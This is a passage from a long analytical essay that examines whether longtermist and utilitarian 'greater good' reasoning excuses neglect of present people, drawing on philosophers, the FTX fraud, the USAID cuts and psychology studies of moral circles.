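Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and the risks of AI, is drawn to utilitarian reasoning but worries about how people use it. In "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)" (2008), he makes an evolutionary argument that ancestors who sincerely believed they should take charge for the good of the tribe, and then used the power for themselves, would have left more descendants than those who openly grabbed it. We should therefore expect people to find it easy to believe that the greater good requires them to seize power or break a rule. Having that thought is only weak evidence that it is true, because it would probably occur to them even if it were false.

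Yudkowsky thinks this gives people who care only about consequences a reason to obey strict rules against cheating, lying and killing. He accepts that pushing one man would have the best result if it really were the only way to save five, but he denies that a human being can ever be as certain of this as the story requires. The advice protects people well against harm that somebody does to them, but it does less for people whom a donor or a government declines to help, because neglect rarely breaks a rule that everyone recognises.

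Gregory Lewis, a doctor involved in effective altruism, describes a subtler temptation in his 2016 essay "Beware surprising and suspicious convergence". He imagines a man who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his friend replies that she cares mainly about human welfare, the man says that the opera is best for that too. He may be right, but it would be a remarkable coincidence. If someone ranked a hundred projects by how much they help the arts and again by how much they improve welfare, and the two rankings were unrelated, the chance that the same project topped both would be one in a hundred. Even if the rankings were fairly similar, the top project in one would often not be the top project in the other.

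Lewis's point applies to both sides of the empathy dispute. Jenrick's welfare cuts were supposed to both save money and rescue the claimants. Longtermists sometimes say that AI safety is the best cause both for future people and for people alive today. Such coincidences sometimes have innocent explanations, and the longtermists have one, since extinction would also kill everyone alive now. That shows that AI safety work helps both groups, but not that it is the best cause for both. Liu and Ditto's participants resembled the opera lover, because they believed that nearly everything they thought right in itself also worked.

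Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, objects to the idea of maximising at all. In "EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous" (2022), he points out that maximising one thing means sacrificing everything else to it whenever they conflict. This makes sense only for people who are sure they have picked the right thing, and effective altruists disagree about what they are trying to maximise. He thinks the movement has mostly avoided disaster because its members are more moderate than its central idea, and keep their promises and treat people decently without stopping to calculate. He wants them to keep trying to do a great deal of good but to treat ordinary decency as a limit on the project, which would also leave less room to use the greater good as an excuse.

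### Four tests for rationalisation

Together, the experiments and the warnings suggest four questions to ask about anyone who cites the greater good.

1. Did the person state the reasoning before making the choice?
2. Does the person apply it when it is inconvenient?
3. Do the person's estimates move with the answer he or she wants?
4. Would the person act the same way without it?

Timing is the easiest to check, because speeches, emails and grant reports have dates. A foundation that publishes its criteria in January and announces its grants in June has much less room to invent reasons than one that does both on the same day. But an early statement doesn't prove good faith. The students who read both trolley stories had adopted a principle before they reached the second, but the name in the first had influenced their choice. So it also helps to know what case the person had in mind when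 he first declared the principle.

The test of inconvenience comes closest to what Uhlmann and colleagues did, and anyone can try it by changing who is affected. If a politician says that a country must harden its heart against individual migrants for the sake of the majority, would he say the same about individual farmers or pensioners who vote for him? It is even more telling if the speaker accepts a personal sacrifice. *Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Simpson, 2024), a doctoral thesis, links reflective thinking with utilitarian answers both when the thinker would make the sacrifice and when someone else would. These dilemmas are hypothetical, though, and imaginary sacrifices are easy to make, so a longtermist who gives away a third of her salary provides better evidence than any questionnaire could.

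Self-serving changes to estimates are harder to spot, since honest people also change their minds, so the direction of the changes matters. If a charity's estimate of the risk of extinction falls, and its estimate of how much a dollar can reduce that risk rises just enough to keep its favourite project on top, an outsider should be suspicious. A good precaution is to get the estimates from someone who doesn't know which option the figures will favour, or to write down beforehand what figure would change the decision. It also helps to ask what new evidence prompted a revision, since Liu and Ditto's readers revised their views on deterrence after an essay that contained no information about it.

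Asking people whether they would act the same without the argument is little use, since almost everyone in the lifeboat study denied that race made a difference. Their history is a better guide. If a donor gave to bednets for ten years and moved her money after reading Greaves and MacAskill, the argument changed what she did. It did not change the actions of a man who was already cutting the same budgets before he heard the argument about future generations. He may still sincerely believe it, since people can have two good reasons for one act. But if he would cut the budgets anyway, persuading him that the argument is wrong would not bring back any clinics.

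## What have critics accused longtermism of excusing, and do the cases bear them out?

Writers objected to sacrificing living people for a promised future long before anyone used the word "longtermism". The Russian exile Alexander Herzen wrote *From the Other Shore* after watching the European revolutions of 1848 fail. In it, a speaker asks whether we want to condemn everyone alive today to be "caryatids supporting a floor for others some day to dance on". Caryatids are the stone women who hold up the roofs of some Greek temples. Isaiah Berlin, in an essay on Herzen for The New York Review of Books, read the book as an attack on people who excuse the slaughter of thousands by promising happiness to millions. Berlin stressed that we know very little about the future, so the deaths are certain but the promised happiness may never come.

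Herzen may support Berlin's case less than Berlin thought. As a blogger noted in *The Invisible Future* (2025), the line about caryatids comes from a dialogue, and the same speaker foresees a revolution that will bury the innocent with the guilty, as at Pompeii. The speaker believes that each generation has its own value, whatever comes after it, but someone can believe that and still do nothing while a generation perishes.

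In *Utopia and Violence*, a 1947 address in Brussels, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that no generation should suffer for the sake of later ones, even for the promise of more happiness or more generations to enjoy it. All generations pass away, so a principle that sacrifices this one for the next would then sacrifice the next for the one after it. He wanted governments to fight poverty, disease and illiteracy directly, because people can agree that these are evils. He thought people can't settle by argument what an ideal society would look like, so those determined to build one end up using force.

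Popper's regress is a problem for strong longtermism because a donor in the year 3000 could repeat Greaves and MacAskill's reasoning and pass over the sick people of her own time. Longtermists can avoid this if the present is uniquely important, as Parfit thought when he wrote that we live during the "hinge of history". But MacAskill (2020) argues in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that it is not. A longtermist who thinks a better time to act may lie ahead might save her money for it, and so might her successors.

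The rest of Popper's argument is a weaker objection to longtermism. Preventing a pandemic requires no blueprint for an ideal society, and Popper himself wanted governments to fight epidemics. He also accepted duties to the next generation. His objection fits Bostrom's arithmetic about settling the galaxy much better, because Bostrom weighs the happiness of people who may never exist against the misery of people alive now.

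### What Torres, Singer and Crary claim

Émile Torres, a former longtermist, revived the charge in *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (Current Affairs, 2021). Torres imagines Greaves and MacAskill in front of two buttons. One saves a million living people, and the other raises by a millionth of a percentage point the chance that 10¹⁴ future people will exist. The expected number of lives is a million either way, so Greaves and MacAskill would have to flip a coin. Torres concludes that longtermism makes every disaster short of extinction look small, which gives its followers a "moral excuse" to dismiss such disasters.

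Torres also argues that rich people like longtermism because it excuses them from worrying much about poverty or climate change and lets them see themselves as better people for worrying about something else.

Critics accuse longtermism both of implying neglect of present people and of serving rich donors. The first accusation does not depend on longtermists' wealth or sincerity, but the second depends on how donors use the doctrine. Torres's evidence about donors is mostly that rich people like the view and would benefit from believing it. That is suggestive, but it is also true of many sound views.

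Peter Singer made only the first accusation, and cautiously. In *The Hinge of History* (2021), he warned that thinking about everything in terms of extinction can shrink current problems "to almost nothing" and justify almost anything that improves humanity's odds of survival. He pointed out that Lenin and Stalin used Marx's vision of history to justify their crimes. He did not think today's longtermists would condone atrocities, but noted that Marx hadn't imagined a regime terrorising people in his name either. He advised reducing extinction risk in ways that also help people now. If we do live at a decisive moment, he thought, helping people out of poverty and into school is about as likely to improve the future as anything else, and if we don't, it will still have been worth doing.

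Some effective altruists who discussed the essay online thought the warning would count against too many other views. Somebody could have told the young Singer, for example, that his concern for billions of farmed animals might one day justify violence. This is fair, since people can abuse any view that ranks some problems above others. But another participant noted that someone who believes in rights rejects atrocities on principle, while a utilitarian can reject them only by predicting that they will turn out badly.

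Singer's practical advice has a different weakness, the suspicious convergence that Gregory Lewis warned about. It would be remarkable if the schools and clinics that Singer already supported were also the best protection against an engineered virus. He has to say that we know too little for more targeted work to do any better, which is hard to believe about asteroid detection. Some longtermists have still welcomed the idea that helping people now protects the future. A defence of longtermism from the Prindle Institute (2022) uses it to answer the worry about fanaticism, because just societies and educated people will cope better with future crises.

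Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School, is most interested in whom longtermism serves. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), she grants that many longtermists, including donors, are sincere. But she thinks that adding up wellbeing from an abstract point of view hides injustice, because recognising an injustice requires knowing its history. The method leaves out how donors made their money, and she believes this omission explains longtermism's funding better than the quality of its arguments does.

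Explaining why billionaires fund an idea doesn't show that the idea is false. Longtermism also implies that they should give most of their money away, which is inconvenient for them. But Crary is right about how the standard examples work. Shivani simply has $10,000, and the only question is how she should spend it. A careful longtermist would count any harm she did in earning it, but nothing in the example prompts anyone to ask about it.

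### The replies on quotation, harm and uncertainty

Avital Balwit, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute, accused Torres of quoting selectively. Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk should be priority "number one, two, three and four", but he was describing what standard utilitarianism implies. He called the collapse of civilisation a small misstep for mankind, then added that perhaps we should regard both collapse and extinction as unimaginably bad. Balwit also defended Beckstead, whose remark about saving lives in rich countries had appalled Torres. Beckstead wrote it as a graduate student, when he was earning about $20,000 a year and giving thousands of dollars to fight poverty abroad.

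Torres replies in *A Harmful Idea* that the target was the view, not the individuals, and that calling both outcomes unimaginably bad does not change Bostrom's priorities. Torres is right about the priorities, because a longtermist who mourns the victims of a famine may still spend the money elsewhere. But Beckstead's donations count against the other accusation. He gave from a small income to causes that his own argument ranked lower, so he was hardly looking for an excuse to do nothing.

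MacAskill's main answer to the fear of atrocities is that longtermists should accept limits on what they may do. In *What We Owe the Future*, he says that calculations that seem to justify serious harm for good ends are almost never correct in practice. Torres doubts that such limits would survive, citing Bostrom's discussions of global surveillance and pre-emptive force. Bostrom was considering what might be necessary if new technology let a handful of people destroy civilisation, and did not recommend those policies for today. Still, limits are harder to defend when the catastrophe to be prevented is greater. Limits on harming people also do not require longtermists to help someone who needs a bednet.

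MacAskill also appeals to moral uncertainty. Nobody can be sure which moral theory is true, so he thinks we should give some weight to several, including those that emphasise rights and special duties to people close to us. Whether this protects people alive now depends on how we combine the theories.

Suppose the donor with $1 million is 99 per cent sure that creating happy people has no value, and 1 per cent sure that it is as good as saving lives. If the risk of extinction is 0.01 per cent per century, her gift to extinction research is worth 10 lives in this century and 99,990 in later ones. One per cent of 99,990 is about 1,000, so the research is worth about 1,010 lives to her, compared with 200 for bednets. She should fund the research, although she is almost certain that the later lives don't count. The philosopher Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord, who co-founded effective altruism with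 MacAskill, published a general version of this result in 2017.

She could instead treat the theories like parties in a parliament, as Bostrom has suggested, and give each control of a share of her budget. Then 99 per cent of the money would go to bednets. Moral uncertainty therefore gives her a good reason not to steal for the sake of the future, but whether it gives her a reason to help the poor depends on her method.

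### Sam Bankman-Fried

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 seemed to prove the critics right. MacAskill had met its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and encouraged him to earn a lot of money and give it away. Bankman-Fried later set up the FTX Future Fund to support longtermist projects. MacAskill advised the fund, and Crary reports that it committed $14 million to his Centre for Effective Altruism.

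Bankman-Fried was open about his unusual attitude to risk. Most people avoid large gambles because a second million dollars would improve their lives less than the first. He argued that this doesn't apply to someone who gives the money away, because there are always more lives to save. In March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him on a podcast about a game with a 51 per cent chance of doubling everything of value in the world and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it all. Bankman-Fried had a few quibbles about the set-up, but said that he would play and keep playing.

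Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02. After ten rounds, the expected value is 22 per cent higher than at the start, but the chance that anything still exists is about one in 840. Greaves and MacAskill worry about this kind of fanaticism, but Bankman-Fried was running a business that held other people's savings.

FTX secretly let Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, draw on customers' deposits. Alameda used the money for investments, property and political donations, among other things. When customers rushed to withdraw, about $8 billion was missing. In November 2023, a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. In March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

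Bankman-Fried maintains that FTX was never insolvent, and its administrators later recovered enough to repay customers the dollar value of their holdings on the day of the bankruptcy. Kaplan was unmoved, and compared him to a thief who takes stolen money to Las Vegas, wins, and asks for a shorter sentence because he can pay it back. He also thought Bankman-Fried's main regret was making "a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught".

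Bankman-Fried's later statements about his ethics are hard to interpret because he had reasons to shape his image each time. Days after the bankruptcy, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper asked him in a message whether the ethics had been mostly a front. He said a lot of it had been, and described a game in which people say the right things so that everyone will like them. He later claimed he had meant corporate public relations, not the causes he cared about. At his sentencing, he called his decisions neither selfish nor selfless, just bad. His conduct before the collapse is better evidence than these statements.

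Bankman-Fried does fairly well on the test of timing, since he was a utilitarian before he was rich and explained his views on risk long before anyone accused him of fraud. He does worse on the test of inconvenience. He gave away large sums, but according to Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, he also lived in a $35 million penthouse and flew by private jet while effective altruists told the public how modestly he lived. His customers carried the risk without knowing it. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that she drew up seven versions of a balance sheet for lenders and that he chose one that concealed the borrowing. The concealment suggests he did not think the gamble was fair to the people whose money was at stake.

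Nobody can say whether he would have committed the fraud without his philosophy, since plenty of people commit fraud without one. If the philosophy did contribute, it was probably through his willingness to take any bet with a positive expected value. He could have reasoned the same way if all the money had been going to bednets, so the reasoning did not depend on concern for the far future.

The FTX case gives Crary's argument about donors more support. MacAskill resigned from the Future Fund the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy and condemned the apparent fraud as a betrayal. But Crary cites reporting that effective altruists had been debating Bankman-Fried's ethics since 2018. The movement depended on his money, so it had a strong incentive not to examine how he made it.

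### Musk and the end of USAID

The most serious accusation concerns the US Agency for International Development. Fortune (2025) reports that the agency had provided over 40 per cent of global humanitarian funding. Trump froze foreign aid on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Lambert (2026) reports in *It's the first study to gauge what actually happened with HIV deaths* that an American-funded clinic in Kitwe, Zambia, which gave out free HIV medicine, closed suddenly later that month. Two weeks after the inauguration, Musk boasted that he had put the agency "through the woodchipper".

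Musk knew about longtermism. In August 2022, he recommended MacAskill's book to more than 120 million followers. Torres adds that earlier that year MacAskill had privately tried to interest Musk in buying Twitter with Bankman-Fried.

But Musk's stated reasons for closing the agency had little to do with the far future. He called it a criminal organisation and a nest of radical leftists who hated America. He complained of waste and fraud, and warned that government deficits would bankrupt the country, although foreign aid was only about 1 per cent of federal spending. He denied that the cuts had killed anyone, rather than arguing that they would save more people in the long run than they killed. In March 2025 he wrote that nobody had died from "a brief pause to do a sanity check". The columnist Nicholas Kristof answered in the New York Times with the names of children in South Sudan, including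 Peter Donde, a ten-year-old orphan with HIV who died after the health worker who helped him get his medicine lost her job.

Several teams have estimated the total number of deaths. Devex, an international development news site, described the estimate by Brooke Nichols of Boston University. Kenny and Sandefur (2025), in *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts*, made theirs for the Center for Global Development, a Washington research institute. The largest projections come from a 2025 study in the Lancet and from *Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* (2026) in Lancet Global Health.

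| Estimate | Cuts it covers | Method | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet, 2025 | American aid through USAID, to 2030 | Relates past USAID spending to death rates, then projects forward | Over 14 million, about a third of them small children |
| Lancet Global Health, 2026 | Aid from all donors, to 2030 | Relates past aid to death rates in 93 countries, then projects forward | 9.4 million if current trends continue, 22.6 million if cuts are severe |
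| Kenny and Sandefur, 2025 | American aid, to the end of the 2025 financial year | Combines the money withdrawn with estimates of lives saved per dollar | 500,000 to 1 million based on spending, 670,000 to 1.6 million based on new commitments |
| Nichols, reported in 2026 | USAID's health programmes so far | Models the effect of lost services | Over 787,000 |

These figures measure different things. The 2026 projection is larger partly because other rich countries were cutting aid too. Devex reported the Center for Global Development's estimate as 1.6 million deaths a year, which is the top of Kenny and Sandefur's range. The Lancet's 14 million deaths works out at more than 2 million a year, at least twice Kenny and Sandefur's estimate based on spending. It is higher partly because it assumes that the cuts continue and the agency disappears.

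All four estimates rely on models, and the models could be wrong in the same direction. CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030* reports that higher aid was associated with a 39 per cent fall in deaths among young children over two decades. Part of that association may exist because donors favoured countries that were already improving. Other donors or local governments may replace some of the lost money. Researchers have only recently begun to count actual deaths, starting with HIV. Even so, for Musk to be right that nobody died, every estimate would have to be wrong by at least hundreds of thousands of deaths, and Kristof's reporting would have to be false.

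Musk's denial is evidence that he was not reasoning as a longtermist. A longtermist who wanted to justify the cuts would admit the deaths and argue that something more important outweighed them. Musk said there were none, so he had nothing to outweigh. His estimate of zero fails the test about convenient estimates, but he seems to have been protecting his belief that the agency was worthless.

The other tests also point away from longtermism. Musk praised MacAskill well before the cuts, so longtermism could have influenced them. But Trump had proposed deep cuts to foreign aid in his first term, and conservatives had attacked such aid for decades before the word "longtermism" existed. The cuts would probably have happened even if Musk had never heard of MacAskill.

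The USAID cuts also damaged things that longtermists care about. USAID paid for monitoring of dangerous diseases in dozens of countries, and Greaves and MacAskill rank preparing for pandemics far above bednets on all but their most cautious estimate. The administration didn't move the savings to asteroid detection or AI safety. Musk's talk of empathy for civilisation suggests that longtermism may have reassured him in some general way, but there is very little evidence that it drove the decision.

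### Climate change

Critics have a stronger case when they say that longtermists rank climate change low. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of climate change causing an existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 1,000, against 1 in 10 for AI. Crary notes that Ord thinks 13 degrees of warming would be an unprecedented calamity but would not destroy humanity's prospects. Torres (2022) complained in *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change* that this literature gives readers a "rosy picture of the climate crisis".

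It is unfair to call this view of climate change "rosy". One reader answered Torres by quoting the sources Torres had cited. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that MacAskill co-founded, warns that climate change could put millions of people into poverty. John Halstead, who researched the subject for MacAskill's book, calls climate change one of the most important problems in the world. He argues that engineered viruses, AI and nuclear war are "more pressing on the margin because they are so neglected". Governments and companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on climate change, so an extra million dollars makes less difference there than in a field that receives little.

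The argument from neglect doesn't depend on future people. A donor who cares only about those alive today could use it to choose malaria over solar power. But it assumes that others will keep funding climate work. A private donor can reasonably assume this, but a government that used the argument to cut its climate budget would remove the spending the argument relies on.

The estimates of extreme warming are more doubtful. MacAskill guessed that farming would still be possible after 15 degrees of warming, because in most regions the heat would not pass the lethal limit for crops. The same reader, who was defending longtermists on other points, called this nonsense. Maize and rice die at around 45°C, but they lose almost their whole harvest if temperatures reach the low thirties while they flower. If that is right, MacAskill used the wrong threshold and made climate change look less threatening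 to humanity's survival than it may be. Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in 2022 that scientists had studied such extreme outcomes far too little, which is a reason for longtermists to be less confident in ranking climate change low.

One convenient mistake doesn't prove motivated reasoning, and MacAskill's other statements don't suggest that he wants people to ignore climate change. He describes the shift away from fossil fuels as a proof of concept for longtermism because it helps people now and for centuries to come.

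Crary objects that longtermists discuss climate change without discussing injustice. MacAskill does say that warming could badly harm poor farming countries that did little to cause it, and calls this a "colossal injustice". But she complains that he treats it as something that may happen and doesn't ask what anyone owes those countries. He and Ord also say little about the people climate change is already killing or driving from their homes. This is the neglect of present people that critics have in mind, but it consists of omissions from two books, and we can infer little about the reasons for them.

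### Harms from today's AI

Crary (2026) has since extended her criticism to artificial intelligence, telling a Dutch audience in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* that longtermism presents the building of superhuman machines as humanity's most important charitable project. She thinks this lets AI companies play down the harm they are doing now through biased algorithms, lost privacy, exploited workers and heavy use of energy. As an example of the attitude, she quotes Geoffrey Hinton's remark that such concerns are not "as existentially serious as" machines taking over. Hinton is a computer scientist who helped invent the technology and had left Google to warn about it, not a longtermist philosopher, but strong longtermism recommends the same ranking.

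She also doubts that language models will ever become agents with aims of their own, so she considers the danger longtermists fear largely imaginary. That argument was already weak in April 2026, when companies were selling systems that could plan and carry out long tasks by themselves. The present harms deserve attention whether or not she is right about this.

In a 2025 study, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from those harms. They showed news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Headlines about existential danger made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. This is evidence against distraction among the public, although politicians and donors have limited budgets and may respond differently.

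A 2024 California bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophe. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, co-sponsored it, and the center had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, the main funder of longtermist work. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. People who were only providing cover for the industry would not have promoted a law that its biggest companies were fighting. But the bill was about mass casualties and attacks on infrastructure, and did little about the everyday harms on Crary's list.

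Her charge fits Musk better. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking every laboratory to pause training the most powerful AI systems for at least six months, for the sake of humanity. The same month he incorporated an AI company, xAI, which went on to build such systems. He did back the California bill the next year, even though it would have applied to xAI too.

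## Do people who care about distant and future people care less about those near them?

The suspicion that people who care about distant strangers neglect those close to them is much older than longtermism. In *Bleak House* (1853), Charles Dickens introduced Mrs Jellyby in a chapter called "Telescopic Philanthropy". She spends her days dictating letters about a settlement on the Niger, while one of her children falls downstairs and another gets his head stuck in the railings. She tends to look into the distance, as if her eyes "could see nothing nearer than Africa". Esther Summerson, the novel's heroine, would rather help the people immediately around her and let her circle of duty widen naturally, which is close to what JD Vance meant by the order of love. Dickens distrusted missions to Africa, but he supported some distant projects. In his magazine he promoted Caroline Chisholm's scheme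 for helping poor families emigrate to Australia, though he was haunted by her children's dirty faces and modelled Mrs Jellyby partly on her.

Some conservatives now accuse progressives of the same fault, which they call "telescopic altruism". The charge seems to fit longtermists even better, since they care about people who may not be born for centuries. It can mean that someone cares more about strangers than about her own family, which would be odd and probably rare. It can also mean that she puts her family first but gives them less time, money and attention than she would if she cared about nobody else. The second claim is much more plausible, and evidence that people rank their families first doesn't refute it.

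### What the heatmap shows

The accusation usually comes with a pair of heatmaps from Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019), *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*. Each map has concentric rings, with hotter colours where more people clicked. Conservatives tended to click towards the centre and liberals towards the outside. According to Dolan (2026), in *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong*, right-wing commentators and the US Department of Homeland Security have used the maps to claim that liberals care more about strangers and animals than about their friends and family.

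Waytz and colleagues recruited 131 Americans online, including 64 liberals and 36 conservatives, and asked them to click on the one of 16 rings that best represented the *extent* of their moral circle. The innermost ring stood for immediate family, the seventh for everyone in one's country, the ninth for people on all continents, the fourteenth for all living things, including plants, and the last for everything in existence. A click therefore marks where a person's concern stops, not how much she cares about anyone within that limit. A woman who would die for her children but also thinks it wrong to torture a frog should click far from the centre.

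Waytz and colleagues contributed to the confusion by describing the maps in their caption as indicating "highest moral allocation". That phrase fits a different task, in which the same participants divided 100 "moral units" among the 16 categories. The instructions compared the units to a currency for being charitable, empathetic and generous. The categories didn't overlap this time, so a unit given to one's cousins did not also count for one's children. More conservative participants gave more units to humans (a correlation of 0.32), while more liberal participants came closer to treating humans and non-humans equally.

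This result supports the critics' case more than the heatmap does, because every unit given to a whale was one that no human received. But the main analysis groups family with all other humans, so it doesn't show whether liberals gave less to their children or to strangers abroad. Because a fixed total forces people to take from one group to give to another, Waytz and colleagues repeated the task with 263 people who could hand out as many units as they liked. The correlation between conservatism and the share going to humans fell to 0.14, and liberals and conservatives gave humans about the same amount. Individual totals ranged from 10 units to 10⁵³, so it's hard to know what a unit meant to each participant.

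In another of their studies, 3,364 visitors to a psychology website answered questions about love. Conservatives reported more love for their families, but the correlation was 0.065, so politics accounted for less than 0.5% of the variation. Liberals reported more love for friends by the same small margin, and more love for people in general by a somewhat larger one.

Law, Bae and colleagues have since tested the popular reading of the heatmap in *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion* (2026). They asked people to rate each kind of person or creature separately, from 0 (outside the moral boundary) to 3 (the inner circle), so participants could rate strangers above relatives. In a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, those who gave higher ratings to people from other groups also tended to rate their own relatives higher. Both liberals and conservatives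 put family and friends first, in this sample and in two further online samples of 3,201 and 899 people.

The 899 participants also had to divide 100 points among the groups. Liberals gave slightly fewer to family and friends than conservatives did, and more to plants and future generations, although family and friends still received the most. Law told Dolan that the political differences in concern for distant groups were modest, often explaining 1 to 3 per cent of the variation. These studies give almost no support to the idea that liberals rank strangers above their families. They do suggest that when the total is fixed, some of the concern liberals show for distant groups comes out of their families' share.

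### Do kindness at home and kindness abroad go together?

In *Against The Concept Of Telescopic Altruism* (Astral Codex Ten, March 2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues that critics compare unlike things. They see an American angry about 50,000 deaths in Gaza and ask why she isn't thinking about her neighbours. Alexander assumes she would also be angry if an army killed 50,000 of her neighbours. She may well pay less attention to opioid overdoses, which kill about as many Americans every year, but so do most people, because explosions are more dramatic. He suspects that the critics care about their neighbours a million times as much as about Gazans, and are accusing people who care "only" a thousand times as much of preferring Gazans.

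Alexander's argument refutes the claim about ranking, but Mrs Jellyby might have passed his test too, since she would surely have been appalled by a massacre in her own street. Her fault was how she spent her days, which a question about hypothetical massacres doesn't test.

Alexander also proposes an opposite theory, "correlated altruism", on which all compassion has the same source. He cites the humorist Dave Barry's observation that a person who is nice to you but rude to the waiter isn't a nice person. If so, someone who is kind to strangers is more likely to be kind at home. He points out that Democrats tend to support both food aid abroad and free school lunches in America, and that they supported stronger measures against Covid-19 than Republicans did. He also cites state-by-state statistics on family life, but concludes only that there is no sign that liberals make worse spouses or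 parents.

Ben Hoffman, in *Telescopes Need Good Lenses*, replies that these indicators are unreliable. Liberal states have lower divorce rates partly because couples there are more likely to live together without marrying. A young couple who split up after three years would add to the divorce figures in Oklahoma but might not be counted in California. Figures for child abuse probably reflect how diligently each state records it, since neighbouring states with similar cultures report very different rates. Hoffman also notes that supporting school lunches is a political position and doesn't prove that the supporters feed their own children well.

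Hoffman is right about the statistics. Even perfect state averages couldn't show whether the people who care about Ethiopia are the same people who treat their children well. But his own evidence is even weaker. He invited his neighbours to make applesauce with their toddlers, and they answered with a flyer for a rally against immigration raids. He takes this as a sign that they are closer to a political cause than to the family next door, though he admits in a footnote that the same neighbours lent him their sled in a blizzard.

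Hoffman's better argument is about feedback. When a man helps his neighbour raise a barn, he sees whether it stands up, and the neighbour can complain or refuse to help him in turn. People who try to help strangers through institutions rarely find out whether they did any good, and the strangers can't hold them to account. Hoffman therefore trusts concern for others most when a helper can check it against his own life, as an athlete can when he treats other people's injuries. He admires the Amish and the Satmar, a Hasidic Jewish group, because people in those communities have to live with those whose conduct they judge. But he thinks duties not to harm people apply at any distance, since they only require people to recognise how little they know.

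Close communities have failures of their own, since a victim may find it hard to accuse somebody whose relatives sit in judgement. People can also learn about distant strangers without meeting them. Researchers can give bednets to some villages before others and count the malaria cases in each, and so learn more about the effects of the nets than most people know about the effects of their kindness at home. This reply doesn't work for the far future, because nobody will ever observe whether a particular donation prevented extinction, and the people it was supposed to help can't tell the donor whether it did. On this point, Hoffman's argument is a much better objection to longtermism than to bednets.

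### Longtermist beliefs and concern for the living

Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) took a more direct approach in *Caring for present and future generations alike*, asking the same people about both groups in six studies with 4,032 participants. Participants rated their agreement with seven longtermist statements from 0 to 100, first for people living 1,000 years from now, then 10,000, 100,000 and a million. The researchers counted anyone who scored at least 75 for the nearest date, and no lower for the later ones, as a longtermist. About a quarter of participants qualified.

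In most of the studies, participants then placed each of 30 entities, such as relatives, members of other groups, animals and people of the distant future, in one of four circles of moral concern. When Syropoulos and colleagues combined all six studies, longtermists scored 0.77 standard deviations higher than other participants for future people. They also scored 0.37 standard deviations higher for people and other entities that exist now, so the average longtermist showed more concern for the present than about 64 per cent of the other participants. In the first study, the gap for members of other groups was 0.32 standard deviations. In two of the studies, longtermists also identified more strongly with their own communities and with other Americans, which a theory of telescopic altruism would not predict.

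One study, with 521 participants, found no reliable difference in concern for present entities, though the larger replication found one. A bigger limitation is that the main results don't compare concern for family and friends separately, the people Mrs Jellyby neglected. All the answers came from questionnaires, so people who like to describe themselves as caring could score high on every scale without doing more for anybody.

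The participants were also ordinary members of the public who agreed with some statements, and Syropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that such participants may differ from people in the longtermist movement. They cite research on people who have pledged at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, and who often have unusually wide moral circles. Those donors have at least given up money for their principles, whereas most of the sample gave up nothing, because they could put both future and present people in the inner circle without taking anything from either. Syropoulos and colleagues concede that longtermists might still favour the future if they had to choose.

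### Dividing a hundred points

The same three researchers soon tested that possibility. In *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion*, Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) tried to make people more longtermist and checked whose share shrank. Some participants imagined a version of Parfit's broken glass example, in which they broke a water bottle on a forest path and heard a child approach. They then read that the harm matters just as much if the child comes along a century later, and wrote about what they could do for future people. Others imagined leading a government committee for future generations and wrote a speech. A control group did neither.

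In the first experiment, as in the earlier surveys, the 1,582 American participants did not have to divide a fixed amount of concern among groups. Both exercises raised concern for future people by about a quarter of a standard deviation, without reducing concern for family and friends. Participants who wrote the speech also showed more concern for present-day members of other groups.

The second experiment gave 1,588 Americans 100 points to divide, with the following average results.

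| Points given to | Control group | Broken bottle | Committee speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family, friends and acquaintances | 65.9 | 62.8 | 61.4 |
| Strangers and people in need | 10.7 | 10.7 | 11.1 |
| Animals and plants | 14.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| Future generations and non-living things | 8.8 | 10.7 | 11.2 |

The last row is what remains of the 100 points after the others, and includes a category for things like rocks. Because the total was fixed, people who gave more points to the future had to give fewer to something else. They took those points from their own circle, and strangers and people in need lost none. This looks like a small case of telescopic altruism, which gives conservatives some support against their opponents. It also weakens the criticism that longtermism takes from the poor, since on this evidence the poor kept their share, though it was small to begin with.

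The shift is weak evidence for either side. The drop for family and friends after the broken-bottle exercise was no longer statistically reliable once Law and colleagues allowed for age, politics, income and religion. Fewer people finished the speech than the other tasks, so those who did may have been unusually willing. Because acquaintances and children are in the same category, we can't tell which of them received fewer points. Law and colleagues report that the pattern also held when they repeated the broken-bottle exercise with 5,605 people in Argentina, Australia, Britain, the Philippines and South Africa.

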